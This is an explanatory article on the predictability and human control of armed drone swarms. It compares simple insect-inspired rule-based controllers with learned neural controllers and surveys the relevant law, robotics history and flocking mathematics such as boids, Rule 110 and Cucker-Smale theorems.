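# Predictability and human control of drone swarms with simple, insect-inspired controllers

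## Simple weapons, swarms and the question of predictability

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that coordinate in flight, so that one person can direct many of them. Armed forces want swarms because they are easy to enlarge and keep working when a few drones fail. Since the mid-2010s, diplomats, lawyers and engineers have asked whether the people who launch an armed swarm could foresee what it would do. Part of the answer depends on the software that steers each drone, which can be very simple.

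Two swarms of twenty drones searching the same stretch of coast for boats can look alike from the beach but have very different controllers. In one, every drone follows a dozen fixed rules, such as "turn away from any neighbour closer than five metres". In the other, every drone runs a neural network trained on millions of simulated flights. Before launch, an inspector can read the dozen rules in a minute but can't usefully read a million network weights. Even so, reading the rules for one drone may not be enough for a commander to predict what twenty will do together in wind and traffic.

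### The terms

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without a human operator intervening. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this kind of definition the "standard view" and attribute it to the US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Human Rights Watch, among others. It specifies the human's role but not how the weapon works, so a weapon needs no intelligence to qualify. Missile interceptors and landmines both count. British doctrine of 2017 was far stricter. It reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which would exclude anything running on a dozen rules. The UK has since softened that definition.

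In the strict sense, a swarm is many machines that coordinate through local sensing or messages, without a central controller directing each one. Military writers often use the word more loosely. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, lists four arrangements that go by the name: a leader commands every machine, tasks pass down through layers, the machines vote and bid among themselves, or coordination arises because each machine responds to its neighbours. Many roboticists would not call the leader-run kind a swarm. Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, report a similar split over drone light shows. Engineers tend to call a show a swarm because hundreds of aircraft form the picture of a bird, while biologists say it isn't one because of how the picture is produced.

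Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that arises from the machines' interactions with one another and their surroundings, and that is not written into any single machine's rules. The flocking of starlings is a common example. Observers know that the birds' responses to one another produce the flock, but the steps in between are obscure. This definition leaves open whether emergent behaviour can be predicted. Vega and Nowzari note that many writers also build surprise into the word. If "emergent" means "what the observer could not predict", emergent behaviour is unpredictable by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

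A minimal-cognition controller is control software that maps a few sensor readings to actions by a small set of fixed rules, with little or no memory, planning or world model. The phrase "minimal cognition" comes from the study of simple organisms and simple robots, and is not an established category of weapon. Ants are the usual inspiration. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *Swarm Robotics*, describe a single ant as a rather simple entity, almost blind, while a colony forages, builds formations and moves large prey. (They add that even one insect is a fairly complex creature. Its complexity just doesn't seem to be enough to explain the colony's.)

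A learned controller is control software, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training or artificial evolution rather than from rules written by a programmer. People often confuse systems that keep learning during operation with systems that stop learning before launch. Much of the alarm in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the record of an expert meeting in Switzerland, was about systems that keep learning, such as target-recognition software that would add new targets to its own library in real time. One participant argued that every such change would in principle require a new legal review, because it would create a new weapon. That objection does not apply to a frozen network, which no longer learns. A frozen network always returns the same output for the same sensor readings, unless its designers have added randomness.

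### What a person may want to foresee

The predictability of a drone swarm can refer to one drone's next action, the behaviour of the group, or the effects of an attack, so a question about it is incomplete unless it specifies which. Being able to predict one does not guarantee being able to predict the others.

A landmine has about the simplest controller possible, which sets off the explosive when there is enough weight on the plate. That action is easy to predict, but nobody can predict who will step on the plate or in which year. The UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) drew this distinction early in the weapons debate, in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), which noted that an action may be predictable even when its results in a particular environment are not. A speaker at the ICRC meeting gave the example of a ground robot that may attack only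 one type of object, under strict limits, but has complete freedom in how it reaches its target. It could do damage on the way by driving through a village.

Group behaviour can be harder or easier to predict than the movements of one machine. Vega and Nowzari treat a group behaviour as a condition on measurements of the whole group. "Milling", for instance, means that the average speed is above zero and that every machine is equally far from the group's centre. (To test for equal distance, they subtract the smallest distance from the largest, divide by the smallest, and require the answer to be zero.) An operator might be quite sure that a swarm will mill without knowing which drone will be where. In other cases, each drone's next turn may follow plainly from its rules and readings, while nobody can tell whether the group will hold together or split in two.

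Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for UNIDIR, examines what "predictable" means. *Mystery Machines* (2020), UNIDIR's announcement of the study, describes "significant ambiguity" over what it means for an intelligent system to be predictable or understandable. The study's abstract, as given in UNIDIR (2023), sets out two demands: a system should do what people expect, and for intelligible reasons. According to *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), which draws on the study, predictability and understandability both depend on who is trying to understand the system and on the environment in which it operates. For example, an operator watching twenty dots on a screen may be baffled by a dozen rules that are clear to the engineer who wrote them.

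A system can be predictable without being understandable, or the reverse. If a neural network has behaved the same way in ten thousand tests, its behavior is predictable in similar conditions, even if nobody can explain why it turns left. A group of drones that follow twelve readable rules may still behave in ways that the person who wrote the rules didn't expect.

Speakers at the ICRC meeting distinguished predictability, which they took to mean knowing how a machine will function in a given context, from reliability, or knowing how often it will function as intended. A drone that finds the boat ninety-nine times in a hundred, by a different route each time, is reliable but hard to predict. If a drone always shuts down in the cold, that behavior is predictable, but the drone is unreliable.

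Verification means showing that a system meets a stated specification, by proof, exhaustive checking or testing. It is only as useful as the specification. For example, a proof that no drone will ever leave a box ten kilometres wide is worth having, but it does not show where in the box the drones will go or what they will do there. There is also no settled way to measure predictability, the quality that commanders most want. In 2021, Spazian and colleagues called metrics and standards for predictability an open technical challenge.

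### Why the law needs foresight

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, includes a rule of distinction, which requires attackers to direct force at military objectives and never at civilians. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The rule of precautions requires those who plan an attack to verify the target, choose their means with care, and call the attack off if circumstances change. These rules bind people. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, told the ICRC meeting that machines do not apply legal rules but run a process, which human commanders must anticipate when they judge whether an attack is lawful. Under these rules, it is therefore most important to foresee an attack's effects, and foreseeing the actions of a machine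 or a group matters because it helps commanders do so.

States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. Informal meetings began in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has continued the work since 2017.

The best-known standard in those talks is meaningful human control. The phrase goes back to Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy, which asked for such control "over individual attacks" and named three requirements. The people responsible must have adequate information about the target area, the reasons for suggesting a target and the likely effects. A human must start the attack by a positive act. The people responsible must also be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 (2015) later explained that, to be "meaningful", control must amount to more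 than a person pressing a button in response to a computer's prompt. The standard remains in dispute. Verbruggen records that Russia found the concept politicising and the United States divisive, and later drafts in Geneva spoke of "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Swarms had already come up at a 2016 CCW meeting. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli quote the chair's summary, which states that with swarms "it would be unclear how meaningful human control could be maintained".

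### Three answers

People who accept all these distinctions still disagree about the two swarms over the coast.

Some argue that simple rules are safer because people can check them. A writer in the trade magazine Uncrewed Systems credits rule-based swarm logic with "predictability and determinism", and adds that if an AI framework can't be deterministic, engineers have to add logic that monitors the mission computer and lets the autopilot bypass it. Article 36 regards opacity as a barrier to a user's understanding of a system, and therefore to predicting outcomes and holding anyone accountable for them. Spazian and colleagues think that feedback loops and other emergent effects may be more likely in systems that rely on machine learning.

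The case for fixed rules should rest on their legibility rather than on determinism. A frozen network can also be deterministic, and rule-based swarms often aren't. Verbruggen notes that engineers program randomness into the machines so that they don't all take the same action at the same moment. The list of rules is short enough to read, and the number of cases for one machine may be small enough for a computer to check them all. That is a solid advantage for a single drone, though even here Spazian and colleagues find it unclear how far the ability to inspect and alter code prevents hidden interactions in highly autonomous systems.

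The opposing argument is that simple rules lose their advantage once many machines respond to one another. Verbruggen argues that verifying that each machine meets its specification does not verify the collective. A drone with ten internal states has only ten states to check, but twenty such drones have 10²⁰ joint states, before counting positions or wind, even though the rulebook still has twelve lines. A UK Government report quotes a military definition of a "complex" system as one with emergent properties, in which small changes may have disproportionate or unpredictable effects on the whole. *The More-than-Human Biopolitics of Swarming* argues that engineers who copy a natural swarm inherit more than the properties they wanted.

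This argument is weaker than it looks. The neural swarm has just as many drones, and their joint states multiply in the same way, so interaction can't make it more predictable than the simple swarm and can at most remove the advantage in predictability that simple rules had. Whether it does depends on whether someone who knows the rules can derive facts about the group without checking every combination of states. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method that explains how individual rules relate to group behaviour, but good methods could still exist for particular sets of rules. They also reject the idea that swarming inevitably means the loss of human control, and Verbruggen thinks verifying the collective is difficult but not fundamentally impossible.

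A third group thinks the controller matters less than limits on where, when and against what people use the weapon. Moyes argued in 2016 that predictability depends partly on the technology but more fundamentally on how it interacts with its environment. In equally complex environments, a weapon is less predictable and harder to control if it operates independently over a larger area and for longer. The open sea may allow a larger area than a town does. The evidence cited most often is air-defence guns. The Dutch peace organisation PAX observes in *Increasing Complexity* (2023) that systems like Goalkeeper and Phalanx, which can fire at incoming projectiles based on sensor input, have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than newer weapons. Among its reasons are that these systems stay in one place and that their users are there with them, so the users know roughly where force will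 fall. A speaker at the ICRC meeting said that C-RAM, a similar American system, runs for limited times and that there had been no reports of collateral damage in eleven years. Another speaker, however, said that Israel's Iron Dome had at times misidentified friendly aircraft as threats.

The landmine also supports this view, since its problems come from how long it lies in the ground and who walks there, and a better controller of the same simplicity would not help. Those who hold this view still care about the technology itself, and Moyes also asked for it to be predictable, reliable and transparent to its users. In 2014, UNIDIR doubted that limits would always hold, because armed forces have repeatedly taken weapons designed for one setting into another. It also asked how anyone would confirm that a weapon out of radio contact had stopped operating autonomously when its time limit expired.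 A gun bolted to a deck is physically held in place, but a flying swarm stays within its permitted area only if its software keeps it there, so an inspector would have to check that software too.

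## How insect-inspired and learned controllers choose actions

A drone's control software consists of rules that somebody wrote, numbers that a training process set, or both. Many times a second, it takes in sensor readings and sends commands to the motors. Written rules and trained numbers differ in how they turn readings into commands, and in how much of that process a person can follow by reading the software.

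### Wires and layers

The simplest controller needs no software. In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg imagined a cart with two light sensors at the front and two driven wheels at the back. A wire runs from each sensor to one wheel, and more light on the sensor makes that wheel turn faster. If each wire goes to the wheel on its own side, a lamp ahead and to the left speeds up the left wheel more than the right, so the cart turns right, away from the lamp. If the wires cross, the cart turns towards the lamp and speeds up as it gets closer. Braitenberg called the cart with uncrossed wires a coward and the one with crossed wires aggressive, partly to show how readily people see character in simple machines.

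Working out a cart's behaviour from its wiring is easier here than working out its wiring by watching it. Shalizi, a statistician who reviewed the book, calls this Braitenberg's law of "uphill analysis and downhill synthesis". But behaviour can be hard to predict even for the designer. If a wheel speeds up as the light gets stronger but slows down past a certain point, the cart may approach a lamp, veer off and circle back. Braitenberg warned readers that they would struggle to imagine all the variations.

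Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, put similar ideas into a real machine at MIT. Brooks built the controller from layers of complete behaviours, whereas most mobile robots of the time sensed their surroundings, built a model of them, planned and then acted. The bottom layer keeps the robot off obstacles. It treats everything the robot's twelve sonars detect as pushing the robot away, with a force that falls with the square of the distance, and moves the robot according to the sum of these forces. The next layer makes the robot wander by picking a new heading every ten seconds or so. The layer above that steers towards distant open space. A higher layer acts by suppression, replacing a signal in a lower layer with its own for a set time. The lower layer keeps running and takes over again if the higher one sends nothing.

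Each layer consists of finite-state machines, which are programs that are always in one state from a fixed list and move to another when written conditions are met. Brooks printed the code of one called Avoid, which has four states. It waits for a force reading and a desired heading, combines them, and checks whether the resulting movement is large enough to matter. If so, it sends the command, then returns to waiting. No module needed more than sixteen states.

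The robot spent a few hours wandering around a laboratory and a machine room. With only the bottom layer running, it sat in open space until something approached, and two people could herd it through doorways, although the code has no rules for herding or doors. Sonar errors sometimes placed its goal behind a wall. The pull of the goal then roughly balanced the push of the wall, the Avoid module discarded the small remaining movement, and the robot stood still until another module detected that it was idle and started a new search. All of this behavior follows from rules that a person can read in an afternoon, but a reader could easily fail to foresee it.

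### Three rules for a flock

Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted to animate birds without drawing a path for each one. Every simulated bird, or "boid", follows three rules about its nearby flockmates: avoid collisions, match their velocity, and stay close to them. Engineers now usually call these rules separation, alignment and cohesion. The easiest way to combine them is a weighted sum:

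new velocity = old velocity + *s* × separation + *a* × alignment + *c* × cohesion

Suppose three drones, A, B and C, fly at the same height and can all sense one another. Separation pushes a drone directly away from any neighbour closer than five metres, by five metres minus the distance between them. Alignment is the neighbours' average velocity minus the drone's own. Cohesion is the arrow from the drone to the neighbours' average position. The weights are *s* = 1, *a* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1, and one step lasts one second. Each pair of numbers below gives the east component first, then the north.

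| Drone | Position (m) | Velocity (m/s) | Separation | Alignment | Cohesion | New velocity | New position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (0, 4) | (−1, 0) | (1, −3) | (2, 4) | (−0.3, 2.9) | (−0.3, 2.9) |
| B | (4, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−4, 4) | (1.1, 2.4) | (5.1, 2.4) |
| C | (0, 8) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (−2, 3) | (2, −8) | (1.2, 0.7) | (1.2, 8.7) |

Drone A's eastward change, for example, is 1 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = −0.3. A and B start four metres apart, which is too close, and end the step 5.4 metres apart.

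Raising the cohesion weight from 0.1 to 0.5, with everything else unchanged, makes the pull towards the group outweigh the push between A and B. The two drones now close in on each other and end the step only 3.0 metres apart. *boids explorer*, an interactive web demonstration, likewise describes the group's motion as sensitive to the balance of the weights.

Reynolds found that weighted averaging worked in ordinary flight but was dangerous in emergencies. When two rules produce urgent accelerations in opposite directions, these cancel, and the boid flies straight into the wall. He therefore ranked the rules and limited each boid's total acceleration, so that each rule can use only what the higher-ranked rules leave. In the example, with a limit of 1 m/s per step, separation uses all the acceleration available to A and B, and they end up 6.3 metres apart even with the higher cohesion weight.

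Apart from its random starting positions, Reynolds's model was completely deterministic, so he could compute any boid's next move exactly. He still wrote of "not knowing how a simulation is going to proceed", which he found charming, though less so as deadlines approached. He spent a lot of time trying to get flocks to go where he wanted.

### What engineers borrow from insects

Reynolds's boids took their neighbours' exact positions from the computer's database. A drone has to sense its surroundings with a small battery and processor, which is why engineers study insects. In *Insect-inspired AI for autonomous robots*, a review in *Science Robotics*, de Croon, Dupeyroux and colleagues (2022) note that a honeybee manages with about a million neurons and the smallest flying wasps with fewer than 10,000.

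One method borrowed from insects uses optic flow, the movement of the scene across an eye or camera. As a drone flies forward, near objects move across its view faster than distant ones, so it can use the flow to judge distance. Honeybees use optic flow to land. During a descent, the ground seems to spread outwards at a rate that depends on speed divided by height. A drone that holds this ratio at 0.5 per second descends at 5 m/s when it is ten metres up and at 0.5 m/s at one metre. It slows smoothly without measuring its speed or height. The method works badly over surfaces without visible texture, which might include a very calm sea.

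The desert ant *Cataglyphis* wanders for hundreds of metres in search of food and then walks home in a straight line. It does this by odometry, which means keeping a running total of the distance and direction travelled. A robot that has gone 30 metres east and 40 metres north can do the same sum and head 50 metres straight back. Small errors add up, so ants also steer by familiar views. De Croon and colleagues describe a robot that combined such methods on outdoor routes of about 100 metres and needed about three megabytes of memory per kilometre. Robots more usually build a detailed map and locate themselves on it, which can take hundreds of megabytes for a single room.

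Engineers also copy reflexes, in which a sensor signal triggers a response almost directly. Models of a locust neuron that responds to looming objects have helped mobile robots detect approaching obstacles. Engineers have borrowed the idea of scent trails from ants. Coin-sized robots called Kilobots have foraged with virtual pheromones, which are marks that exist in software and not as chemicals. These marks store part of a robot's memory outside the robot. An inspector who reads the robot's rules can learn how it responds to a mark, but not where the marks will be an hour into a mission.

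These methods can be enough for a swarm. De Croon and colleagues describe tiny drones that explored unknown, cluttered spaces using a finite-state machine on a microcontroller, a chip far less powerful than a phone's. The designers made this possible by simplifying navigation so that a drone only had to find its way back to base. As of 2022, no study had shown insect-inspired navigation working robustly over long distances and times in large real environments. More recent robots have steered towards whichever side of the view is more familiar, using a network modelled on the mushroom body, a part of the insect brain that learns associations. This method is similar to Braitenberg's cart, with familiarity in place of light, and shows that an insect-inspired controller can also be learned.

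### Training machines to flock

Machines can learn to flock without anyone writing Reynolds's rules into them. Designers decide what each machine can sense, what it can do and how to score the results. Training then sets the policy, which maps sensor readings to actions. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, gets a score (the reward) after each one, and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring actions more likely. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, many machines learn at the same time, which is harder because each has to adapt to others whose behaviour is also changing.

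Brambati, Celani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to flock in open space by avoiding collisions and staying together*, did this in a simulation small enough to follow by hand. Each simulated individual measures only the average distance to its neighbours, sorted into 20 bands, and then chooses one of 11 settings between pure alignment and pure attraction. The training program keeps a table with a row for each band and a column for each setting, and each cell holds an estimate of the penalty for that choice. After each move, the program shifts one estimate towards the penalty just incurred. It often tries settings at random early in training, but later it nearly always picks the one with the lowest estimated penalty in the row.

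The cost of a move is the change it causes in 1/*d* − 2/√*d*, where *d* is the average distance. This value is lowest at a distance of 1. Moving from a distance of 4 to 1 lowers it from −0.75 to −1, a small reward. Crowding in from 1 to 0.25 raises it from −1 to 0, a penalty four times as large as that reward.

The cost formula does not include direction, but groups of 100 learned to fly almost in parallel, with an alignment score of about 0.95, where 1 means identical headings. When only large distances were penalised, the groups formed a compact cloud with no common direction. Either result would be hard to foresee from the formula alone.

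Individuals can share one table during training or each build their own. Sharing worked better in large groups, where the alignment score with 1,600 individuals was about 0.94 for shared training and 0.84 for separate training. Sharing also leaves much less to read, because a group of 100 follows one table of 20 choices instead of 100 tables with 2,000 choices in total.

Most robots face too many situations to list in a table, so designers use a neural network as the policy. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Skill Graphs*, trained ground robots to flock this way. An "actor" network turns what a robot perceives, including at most six nearby robots, into a force that moves it. During training, a second network, the "critic", estimates how much reward an action will bring, and the training program adjusts the actor accordingly. The reward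 incorporates Reynolds's three rules by deducting points when a robot is too far from a neighbour, too close to one, or heading in a different direction from the robots around it.

Other reward functions cover fewer goals. In *Flocking Time and Graph Volume in Nonlinear Cucker-Smale Models with Dynamic Networks* (2026), the reward at each step is 50 times the fall in the variance of the machines' velocities. The controller also gains 100 points if the variance drops below 0.1 and loses 100 if time runs out first. This reward covers alignment but not the distance between machines, so training never penalises a near miss.

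Artificial evolution is an alternative to adjusting one policy step by step. A program creates many random controllers, usually small neural networks, scores each in simulation, and makes altered copies of the best for the next round. De Croon and colleagues warn that evolution can get stuck on mediocre solutions, and that good ones may perform worse on real machines than in simulation (the reality gap). When evolution succeeds, engineers still have to study the resulting controller to find out how it works and where it is weak, sometimes with statistical methods that biologists use on animals.

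### What an inspector can read

Designers of a flocking system can write "keep apart" as an instruction, a score or a limit. Reynolds wrote it as an instruction, so a reader can work out how it affects a boid's next move. Zhu and colleagues wrote it as a score, which indicates what they wanted the robots to do but doesn't prove that the robots do it. *Flocking behavior for dynamic and complex swarm structures* (2026), which describes a hand-written method for drone formations, states it as a limit. No two drones may come closer than a set minimum, and similar limits apply to each drone's distance from the centre and to differences in speed. An inspector could test any swarm against such limits, whatever its controller. The method assumes that each drone follows its assigned positions precisely, which wind may prevent.

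In a neural network, the behaviour is stored in the weights. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, applies a simple function to the total and sends the output to the next layer. A network with 20 inputs, two layers of 64 neurons and two outputs has 5,634 adjustable numbers, and usually none of them on its own represents a distance such as five metres. An inspector can still learn something from the list of inputs. For example, a network that receives no camera image cannot respond to colour.

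With hand-written rules, a swarm's behaviour depends on more than the code. In *Indirect Swarm Control*, Vega, Mattson and colleagues (2023) studied robots with a sensor that detects only whether another robot is in view. Each robot turns one way when it sees another robot and the opposite way when it doesn't. In simulation, this rule produced six group behaviours, including a steady rotating circle, a circle that keeps collapsing and re-forming, and a group that breaks up. The outcome depended on the starting positions and on the number of robots, their speed, their turning rate, and the range and width of their view. On a chart of width of view against number of robots, the steady circle occupied only a thin band. An inspector who knew only the rule couldn't tell which behaviour to expect.

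### Size and origin

People who argue about simple and learned controllers often confuse a controller's size with whether people wrote it or training produced it. Either size can go with either origin, and engineers have built robots with small and large controllers, both hand-written and trained.

| | Hand-written | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| **Small** | Brooks's wandering robot, with modules of at most sixteen states | A landing drone controlled by 35 artificial neurons, described by de Croon and colleagues |
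| **Large** | Shakey, a robot from the late 1960s that modelled its rooms and planned its actions | The flocking robots of Zhu and colleagues, with several trained networks |

The landing drone uses a network of spiking neurons that its designers evolved in simulation. Like neurons in a brain, these send out a brief pulse when their accumulated input crosses a threshold. Brooks cited Shakey, a robot built at the Stanford Research Institute, as one example of the sense, model, plan and act approach. "Large" is a loose term here, since many current networks are far bigger than anything in the table.

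A controller's size mostly affects how much there is to check, while its origin affects whether anyone can explain why each part is there. An engineer can examine every connection in the small 35-neuron network, but nobody chose those connections for a reason, so the engineer has to work out afterwards what they do, a task Braitenberg called uphill analysis. In a long hand-written program, each line was written for a purpose, but nobody may be able to keep all the interactions between the lines in mind.

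The controllers of the twenty-drone swarms on the coast differ in both size and origin, since one has a dozen written rules and the other has millions of trained weights. If the first swarm proved easier to predict, that alone wouldn't show which difference was responsible. A controller can also be both minimal-cognition and learned. Once training stops, the shared table of Brambati and colleagues is a set of 20 fixed rules based on a single measurement. Engineers can also write the rules themselves and let evolution choose the weights. Calling a controller "learned" may therefore obscure how much its size matters for verification.

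### Rules for movement, a network for recognition

Many useful drones would need to recognise objects as well as move around them, and a short list of rules can't describe what a boat looks like from every angle. A designer can therefore combine simple rules for movement with a trained network for recognition. De Croon and colleagues point out that insect-inspired navigation needs so little computing that it leaves capacity free for tasks such as recognising objects. A typical microcontroller draws about 0.4 watts, while a graphics processor they describe for running deep networks on small robots draws 7.5 watts and weighs 85 grams.

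Suppose a rescue drone is searching the coast for drifting boats. The network labels each object in the camera image, and written rules tell the drone to circle anything labelled "boat" at a distance of 20 metres and to keep clear of cliffs and other drones. An inspector can read all the movement rules, and perhaps prove that the drone will never come closer than 20 metres to an object it is circling. But if the network labels a rock as a boat, the drone will still follow the rules and circle the rock.

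The drone's movement is predictable once the label is known, but the label comes from the learned part of the controller, which the inspector can't usefully read. A proof about the circling rule therefore can't establish how often the drone will mistake a rock for a boat and circle it. If another simple rule sends nearby drones to help whichever drone has found a boat, one wrong label may bring several of them to the same rock while the real boat drifts away. This could happen even if every drone followed its movement rules correctly.

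## What mathematics says about groups that follow simple rules

Several drones can end up circling the same rock even though each one follows its rules correctly. Mathematicians have studied how individual rules relate to group outcomes in models much simpler than a drone. They have proved that some models have no general shortcut for predicting the outcome, while in others the group will behave well from any starting state.

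### A row of ones and zeros

Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update at once according to their neighbours' values. Each cell holds 0 or 1. A 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right holds 1, a 1 becomes 0 if the cells on both sides hold 1, and all other cells stay as they are. From a single 1 in a row of 0s, the pattern grows leftwards: 1, 11, 111, 1101, 11111, 110001, 1110011. The rule involves no randomness, so anyone can work out the next row by hand.

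In *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*, Cook proved Stephen Wolfram's 1985 conjecture that Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can. Cook (2009) then gave a recipe for turning any program into a starting row in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*. The sequence 01101001101000 appears in the resulting pattern if and only if the program eventually stops. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. So no procedure can tell, for every starting row, whether that sequence will appear.

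This result needs an endless row and unlimited time. A ring of 20 cells has only about a million possible states, so it must begin to repeat within about a million steps, and a computer can follow it until it does. *The Mirage of Universality in Cellular Automata* (2021) separates predicting a stated number of steps from predicting an unbounded future. Anyone can predict a stated number of steps by running the rule, but there may be no way that is much faster. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) credits Neary and Woods with proving that this problem is "P-complete" for Rule 110. Computer scientists generally believe that extra processors can't speed such problems up much. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) concludes that even eight simple rules, one for each pattern of three cells, can "forbid shortcuts".

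Even without a shortcut, a laptop can simulate an hour of flight for twenty drones that update ten times a second, which is 36,000 rounds of moves. It is harder to account for the exact starting positions and the wind, which nobody knows. Engineers therefore run many simulations with different values, but these cover only the cases they try, whereas a theorem can cover every case.

### Predicting the outline

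A commander may need to know only that the group will stay together and inside the search area. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether such overall behaviour can be predictable when the details are not. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, kept only some of the information about each block, and looked for a new rule that used the blocks alone. The blocks' evolution had to match the original's exactly.

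Rule 184 is a model of one-lane traffic in which a car moves one space to the right if that space is empty and otherwise waits. Israeli and Goldenfeld recorded only whether each pair of spaces held zero, one or two cars. A rule for these three values tracks the traffic jams exactly, without using the position of every car. Rule 146 produces patterns that look random in detail, but one of its coarse versions is a simple rule under which solid black regions shrink at a constant rate.

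Researchers found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules. Rule 110 was among them, but the predictable facts they found about it were trivial, such as that one five-cell pattern can never appear after the start. Someone therefore has to look for a predictable coarse version of each set of rules, and what it predicts may not be what a commander wants to know.

### A flock that provably aligns

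Cucker and Smale (2007), in *Emergent Behavior in Flocks*, proved a more useful fact about a group. In their model, each bird keeps shifting its velocity towards the velocities of all the others, and nearer birds count for more. Choi, Ha and Li (2016), in *Emergent dynamics of the Cucker-Smale flocking model and its variants*, write the rule in this form, with the exponent adjusted here to match the 2007 paper:

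rate of change of *v*ᵢ = (*K*/*N*) × Σⱼ ψ(*r*ᵢⱼ) × (*v*ⱼ − *v*ᵢ), where ψ(*r*) = 1/(1 + *r*²)^β

Here *v*ᵢ is the velocity of bird *i*, *r*ᵢⱼ is its distance from bird *j*, *N* is the number of birds and *K* is the overall strength of the influence. The exponent β sets how fast influence fades with distance. A bird 100 metres away has about a tenth of the influence of one alongside if β = 0.25, and about a ten-thousandth if β = 1.

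The main theorem of *Emergent Behavior in Flocks* is that if β is below 1/2, the birds' velocities converge on a common one from any start, and the distances between them stay bounded. If β is 1/2 or more, the theorem guarantees this only for starting positions and velocities that meet a further condition. At the threshold, influence over long distances falls in proportion to 1/distance. (Papers that write the exponent as β/2 put the threshold at 1.)

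Choi and colleagues explain the threshold with two birds on a line. As the birds move apart, each extra metre reduces their relative speed by *K* times the influence at that distance. The most speed they can lose is therefore *K* times the area under the influence curve from their starting distance outwards. If that area is finite, two birds that start out separating fast enough will keep moving apart forever.

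If *K* is 10 per second and influence fades quickly, as 1/(1 + *r*)², two drones that start 4 metres apart can lose at most 10/(1 + 4) = 2 m/s of relative speed. Drones that begin by separating at 1.9 m/s end up flying in parallel 99 metres apart, but those that begin at 2.1 m/s never align and keep separating at more than 0.1 m/s. If influence fades slowly, for example as 1/√(1 + *r*), the area under the influence curve is infinite, so even drones that begin by separating at 100 m/s would end up flying in parallel, about 51 metres apart.

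The model also makes the final velocity predictable. The influences within each pair of birds are equal and opposite, so the flock's average velocity never changes, and the birds converge on it. But the rule doesn't prevent collisions. Choi and colleagues describe an extended version for robots, with extra forces that push each pair towards a chosen distance. The theorem for this version applies only if the flock's starting energy, which combines differences in velocity with errors in spacing, is below a limit.

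### Delays and lost messages

The 2007 theorem assumes that every bird responds to every other bird, however far away, which Cucker and Smale acknowledged was an idealisation. It also leaves out delay, lost messages, wind, obstacles and interference by an opponent.

Even the interval between updates matters. A drone's computer works in steps, and for that case Cucker and Smale had to limit how strongly the birds influence each other. In their example without this limit, two birds copy each other's velocity completely at every step, so they swap velocities forever and never align.

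*A note on the Cucker-Smale model with time delay and communication failures* (Continelli, 2025) proves that a flock still aligns when messages arrive late and contact sometimes stops. The proof requires that the birds have at least a minimum total amount of contact within every period of some fixed length, and that influence fades slowly enough with distance. Differences in velocity then shrink exponentially, at a rate that does not depend on the number of birds. Delay breaks the symmetry between pairs, so an operator can no longer rely on the average starting velocity to predict the final velocity.

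In Continelli's model, all the birds lose contact together and have the same delay. Real radio links fail separately. *Consensus and Flocking under Communication Failures for a Class of Cucker-Smale Systems* (2019) allows each pair its own interruptions, but its proof needs influence to fade more slowly than 1/√distance, whereas 1/distance is enough with full communication. Flocks between the two thresholds may still align, but this proof doesn't cover them. An opponent is harder to include, because someone who can interrupt messages can try to cause the long silences that these theorems assume don't happen.

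### Noise, density and numbers

*Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles* (Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, 1995) describes a simulated flock with random errors. All particles move at the same speed. At each step, a particle takes the average direction of all particles within a fixed radius, including itself, and then turns by a random angle. The order of the group is the size of its average velocity divided by the speed of one particle. It is close to 0 when the particles head in random directions and close to 1 when they all move the same way.

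One rule produced very different groups. In a square 25 radii wide, 300 particles making random turns of at most about 3 degrees formed separate clusters that headed in different directions. They all moved together when the square was 5 radii wide and the turns were just as small. They moved almost at random when the square was 7 radii wide and the turns were as large as 57 degrees.

Order collapses as noise increases towards a threshold. Vicsek and colleagues found that, near the threshold, order is roughly proportional to the gap between the noise and the threshold, raised to the power 0.45. Raising the noise from 10% below the threshold to 1% below therefore removes nearly two-thirds of the remaining order. They described the loss as continuous, but *Phase transitions in swarming systems* (2009) reviews a debate over whether it is. The debate matters to engineers because a gradual decline,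 unlike a sudden jump, gives some warning.

The threshold depends on the density and size of the system. Twenty drones that stay together in tests over one square kilometre may split into groups when spread over 25 square kilometres, because their density is one twenty-fifth as high. Losing drones or adding more to the same area also changes the density. A test at one size and density is therefore weak evidence about how the swarm will behave at another, even when the software is identical.

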